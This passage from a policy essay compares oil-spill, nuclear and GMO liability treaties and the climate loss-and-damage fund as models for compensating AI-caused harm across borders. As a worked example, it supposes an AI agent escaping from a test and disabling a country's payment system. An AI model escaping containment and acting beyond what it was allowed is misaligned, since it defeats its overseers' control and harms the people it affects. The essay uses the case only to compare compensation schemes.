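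Victims cannot sue the crew, the pilot or the company that chartered the ship, unless that person caused the damage deliberately or recklessly. Because liability is channelled to the owner, only one party needs insurance for the spill. The treaty texts in IOPC Funds' *Liability and Compensation for Oil Pollution Damage* (2025) also remove the cap on the owner's liability if the owner caused the damage deliberately or recklessly. An owner can avoid liability altogether only in a few cases, such as war, an exceptional natural disaster or sabotage. By 2025 the funds had dealt with nearly 160 incidents and paid about $1 billion.

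Industry had good reasons to accept this system. The limits made the risk insurable, and shipowners shared the bill with the oil companies that received the cargo. For the recent Marine Honour spill, the fund charged £30 million in its 2024 levy, or about 2 pence per tonne of oil. A refinery that had received a million tonnes owed about £20,000.

Governments had an even easier decision, because a state does not have to pay the levy for its companies unless it has volunteered to. Many of the payers are also in oil-importing countries with coasts of their own to protect, whereas in the climate talks the payers and the claimants were mostly in different countries.

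By March 2025, 145 states had joined the liability convention and 122 had joined the fund. The United States never joined the current system and has its own oil pollution law and fund. Its absence does not deprive victims elsewhere of compensation, because eligibility depends on where the damage occurred, regardless of the ship's flag or the owner's nationality. A tanker from a country outside the liability convention still needs an insurance certificate to enter a member's port.

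Countries could require a similar certificate from any company that sells AI services to their hospitals or banks. The requirement would be harder to enforce for models that anyone can download, because there is no equivalent of a port where officials could check for the certificate.

### Nuclear accidents

Tran recounts that American companies hesitated to invest in nuclear power in the 1950s because one accident could cost more than they owned. Insurers could not estimate the losses, and the federal government did not want unlimited liability either. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 resolved this by requiring private insurance and adding federal cover above it. The industry accepted rules on compensation because it could not get insurance or investment without them.

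European governments used the same layers in the Paris Convention of 1960 and its Brussels supplement. The two treaties now provide at least €700 million from the operator's insurance, €500 million from the state where the nuclear plant stands and €300 million from the member states together. The Vienna Convention of 1963 lets each state set its own liability ceiling.

Both conventions channel claims to the plant's operator rather than to the suppliers of reactors and parts. Germany and Austria contested this when governments drafted the Paris Convention. Tran describes the concern that this rule puts efficient compensation ahead of justice, because a negligent supplier may escape responsibility. Victims also face time limits, which under the Paris Convention are generally ten years for property claims and, under the newer rules, thirty for injuries.

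China and the United States have stayed outside both conventions, although the United States joined a separate nuclear compensation treaty in 2008. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986 and contaminated much of Europe, the Soviet Union belonged to neither convention. It paid its neighbours nothing, even though everyone knew where the contamination had come from. Being able to trace an accident therefore does not guarantee compensation if the source state has refused to join a convention in advance.

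*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes the nuclear model for companies that develop the most advanced AI. They would be strictly and exclusively liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", up to a limit, and would have to carry insurance. The paper answers the objection that a limit encourages carelessness by pointing out that a company can never pay more than it owns. If a company with $2 billion causes $10 billion of damage, unlimited liability alone would get the victims $2 billion, while a $10 billion limit with full insurance would get them the full $10 billion.

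This answer works for a start-up. It is less convincing for Google, which could pay far more than any limit insurers would probably agree to cover. For a company that rich, a limit would be a real reduction in what it owes.

### Genetically modified organisms

Genetically modified crops resemble AI more than oil or nuclear power does. A few companies in a few countries sold a profitable new technology, and importing countries worried about harm that had mostly not occurred. During talks on the Cartagena Protocol, a 2000 treaty on trade in modified organisms, many developing countries wanted to permit trade only if there were rules on who would pay for damage. Developed countries replied that the subject was too complicated for the time available, and the parties postponed the issue.

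Ten years later, the result was the Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol, which took effect in 2018. If a modified organism damages biodiversity, a member state must require the company responsible to repair it, whether or not the company was careless. The state can also make the repairs itself and recover the cost from the company. The Convention on Biological Diversity calls this an "administrative approach" because an authority can order the repairs without going to court. But the protocol created no international fund and did not make insurance compulsory. A farmer whose fields are contaminated has to rely on national law.

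A dispute over financial security, meaning insurance or another guarantee that the money would be available, nearly wrecked the talks. According to Lim's *New treaty on liability for GMO damage*, Malaysia, India, Norway and most African states wanted a provision on it. Brazil, Mexico, Paraguay and South Africa opposed one, even though the draft said only that states "may" require such a guarantee. The compromise still let states require guarantees, provided they did so consistently with their other international obligations, and ordered a study of how the guarantees would work.

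Brazil, Paraguay and South Africa, all developing countries, grew modified crops on a large scale, so the dispute did not simply divide rich countries from poor ones. Developing countries with growing AI industries, such as India, might likewise side with the source states on AI liability.

The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Parties to Nagoya* lists 55 parties to the protocol, including the European Union, India, Japan and the United Kingdom. The United States, Canada, Argentina and China, all large producers of modified crops, have not joined. Brazil signed but did not ratify. Malaysia is not a party either, although the protocol is partly named after its capital. Parties must still apply their rules to organisms from non-parties, so importers kept some protection.

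Meanwhile, six biotechnology companies, including Monsanto, Bayer and Syngenta, made their own offer. Their industry association, CropLife International, said it came from a question critics kept asking: "If your products are so safe, why don't you stand behind them?" Under *The Compact* (2010), the companies bind themselves by contract to repair damage their products cause to biodiversity, even if they took reasonable care. A state can choose whether to bring a claim, but if it does, arbitration binds both sides, and the state must ensure that the company does not pay twice for the same damage.

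CropLife International's *Liability & Redress* explains that the companies stressed they were not setting up a fund. They would pay only for proven damage of a kind they were confident would not happen. AI companies could make a similar promise to foreign hospitals, but after the break-ins of 2026 they would have less reason to expect it to cost them nothing.

The biosafety talks are evidence that starting early is not enough to get governments to agree on strong liability rules. Importing countries raised the subject before there was much harm to pay for, and the main exporting countries still stayed out.

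### A $5 billion failure under three schemes

Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and disables a middle-income country's payment system for several weeks. The country loses $5 billion.

The climate fund provisionally set aside a $20 million grant for Nepal, which is 0.42 percent of the cost of recovery and 0.7 percent of the damage and losses. At those rates, a voluntary fund would give the country with the broken payment system between $21 million and $35 million.

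A nuclear-style treaty would pay much more. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose it used the Paris system's amounts, but in dollars, and both countries had joined. Under full reparation, the country would have to prove that the United States had failed to regulate the company properly and that this failure caused the whole loss.

| Scheme | Who pays | Country receives | Country bears |
|---|---|---|---|
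| Voluntary fund | Donors, as they choose | $21 million to $35 million | About $4.97 billion |
| Capped liability | Company's insurer $700 million, source state $500 million, all members $300 million | $1.5 billion | $3.5 billion |
| Full reparation | Source state | $5 billion | Nothing, except delay |

The capped treaty covers 30 percent of the loss. Ignoring legal costs, a claim for full reparation would be worth more on average only if the country had more than a 30 percent chance of collecting. The United States does not accept the general authority of the International Court of Justice, so the chance is probably far lower. The country should therefore prefer the capped treaty if it can get one.

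The claim for full reparation, though, is worth more than the voluntary fund's payment even with a 1 percent chance of success, since 1 percent of $5 billion is $50 million. In the invented flood, by contrast, the source state's climate breach caused only 0.5 percent of the $5 billion in damage, so a successful claim would bring $25 million, about what the voluntary fund would give. A country harmed by a single AI company therefore has much more to gain from liability and more reason to reject a voluntary offer.

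The capped treaty also looks manageable for the company. If an accident of this size had a 1 percent chance each year, the insurer of the first $700 million would pay an average of $7 million a year and would charge somewhat more. A leading AI company could afford that premium, but a small developer in a poorer country might not, which is one of Tran's worries about compulsory insurance.

### How much one precedent can predict

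The climate talks are a weak basis for any confident forecast about AI compensation, because they are a single case and their outcome arguably depended on accidents such as a hostile US Senate in 2015 and Pakistan's chairing the G77 in 2022.

The other treaties offer a little evidence about whether governments would agree to compensation for AI. Governments agreed to binding payment for oil spills, nuclear accidents and falling satellites, and to a weaker duty on companies for modified organisms. But nobody can estimate the odds of an AI agreement from these examples, because they leave out many failures. The Lugano Convention of 1993, for instance, would have made operators in Europe strictly liable for dangerous activities, but it never took effect.

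The cases are more useful for showing which conditions made agreement possible. Industry could insure its share of the compensation for oil and nuclear accidents, and each space power could imagine being the victim. Neither condition held in the climate talks. Both hold at least partly for traceable AI incidents, so a treaty with capped liability is conceivable, most likely after an accident that also hurts rich countries. Until then, victims will probably have to rely on national law. For diffuse harm, poorer countries seem likely to get at most a voluntary fund with a no-liability clause.

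Negotiators also copy each other, so a single precedent can matter even if it proves little. The island states borrowed a formula from the nuclear conventions in 1991, and in 2023 the parties wrote the oral assurance from 2022 into the text on the Fund. A diplomat who wants to keep liability out of an AI agreement can now copy wording that states have already accepted.

Bittle (2026), in *Nepal hoped for flood aid at COP31. It got nothing*, reports that climate reparations were "dead in the water" at Antalya. Governments that followed Nepal's case may refuse the same wording when they seek compensation for AI harms, or at least demand guaranteed contributions in return.

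### Signs to watch for

The clearest sign of a climate-style bargain would be a sentence in an AI agreement saying that its funding does not involve "liability or compensation". It could appear in Britain's proposed Manchester Compact or in a text from the UN's dialogue on AI. A less obvious sign would be a decision to discuss AI harm only under "capacity building", the usual term for help with skills and equipment. Developed countries similarly kept loss and damage under adaptation. Verbs such as "invite" and "encourage" in the paragraph on money would be another sign.

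Capped liability would probably begin with insurance. Governments might refuse to let companies sell AI for hospitals or power grids without insurance, and insurers might agree on a definition of an AI incident. AI companies might ask for strict liability in exchange for a cap on claims. The United States passed its nuclear liability law three years before the Paris Convention, so an American law on AI insurance could be an early step towards a treaty. A compulsory levy would be stronger evidence of progress towards one. It could be a charge on the computing power large companies use, modelled on the oil fund's charge per tonne.

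Full reparation would require a source state to accept a court's authority over AI disputes, or at least to settle a formal claim from another government. A public register of AI incidents abroad would help claimants prove such a case. The United States and China both opposed Vanuatu's register of climate damage, so their reaction to any attempt to create an AI register will be informative.

AI negotiations could also end as the biosafety ones did, with importing countries joining a liability treaty and the main source states staying out. Signatures and ratifications would show this within a few years. Importing countries would then depend on rules they can enforce at home, such as requiring insurance from every AI company that sells there.
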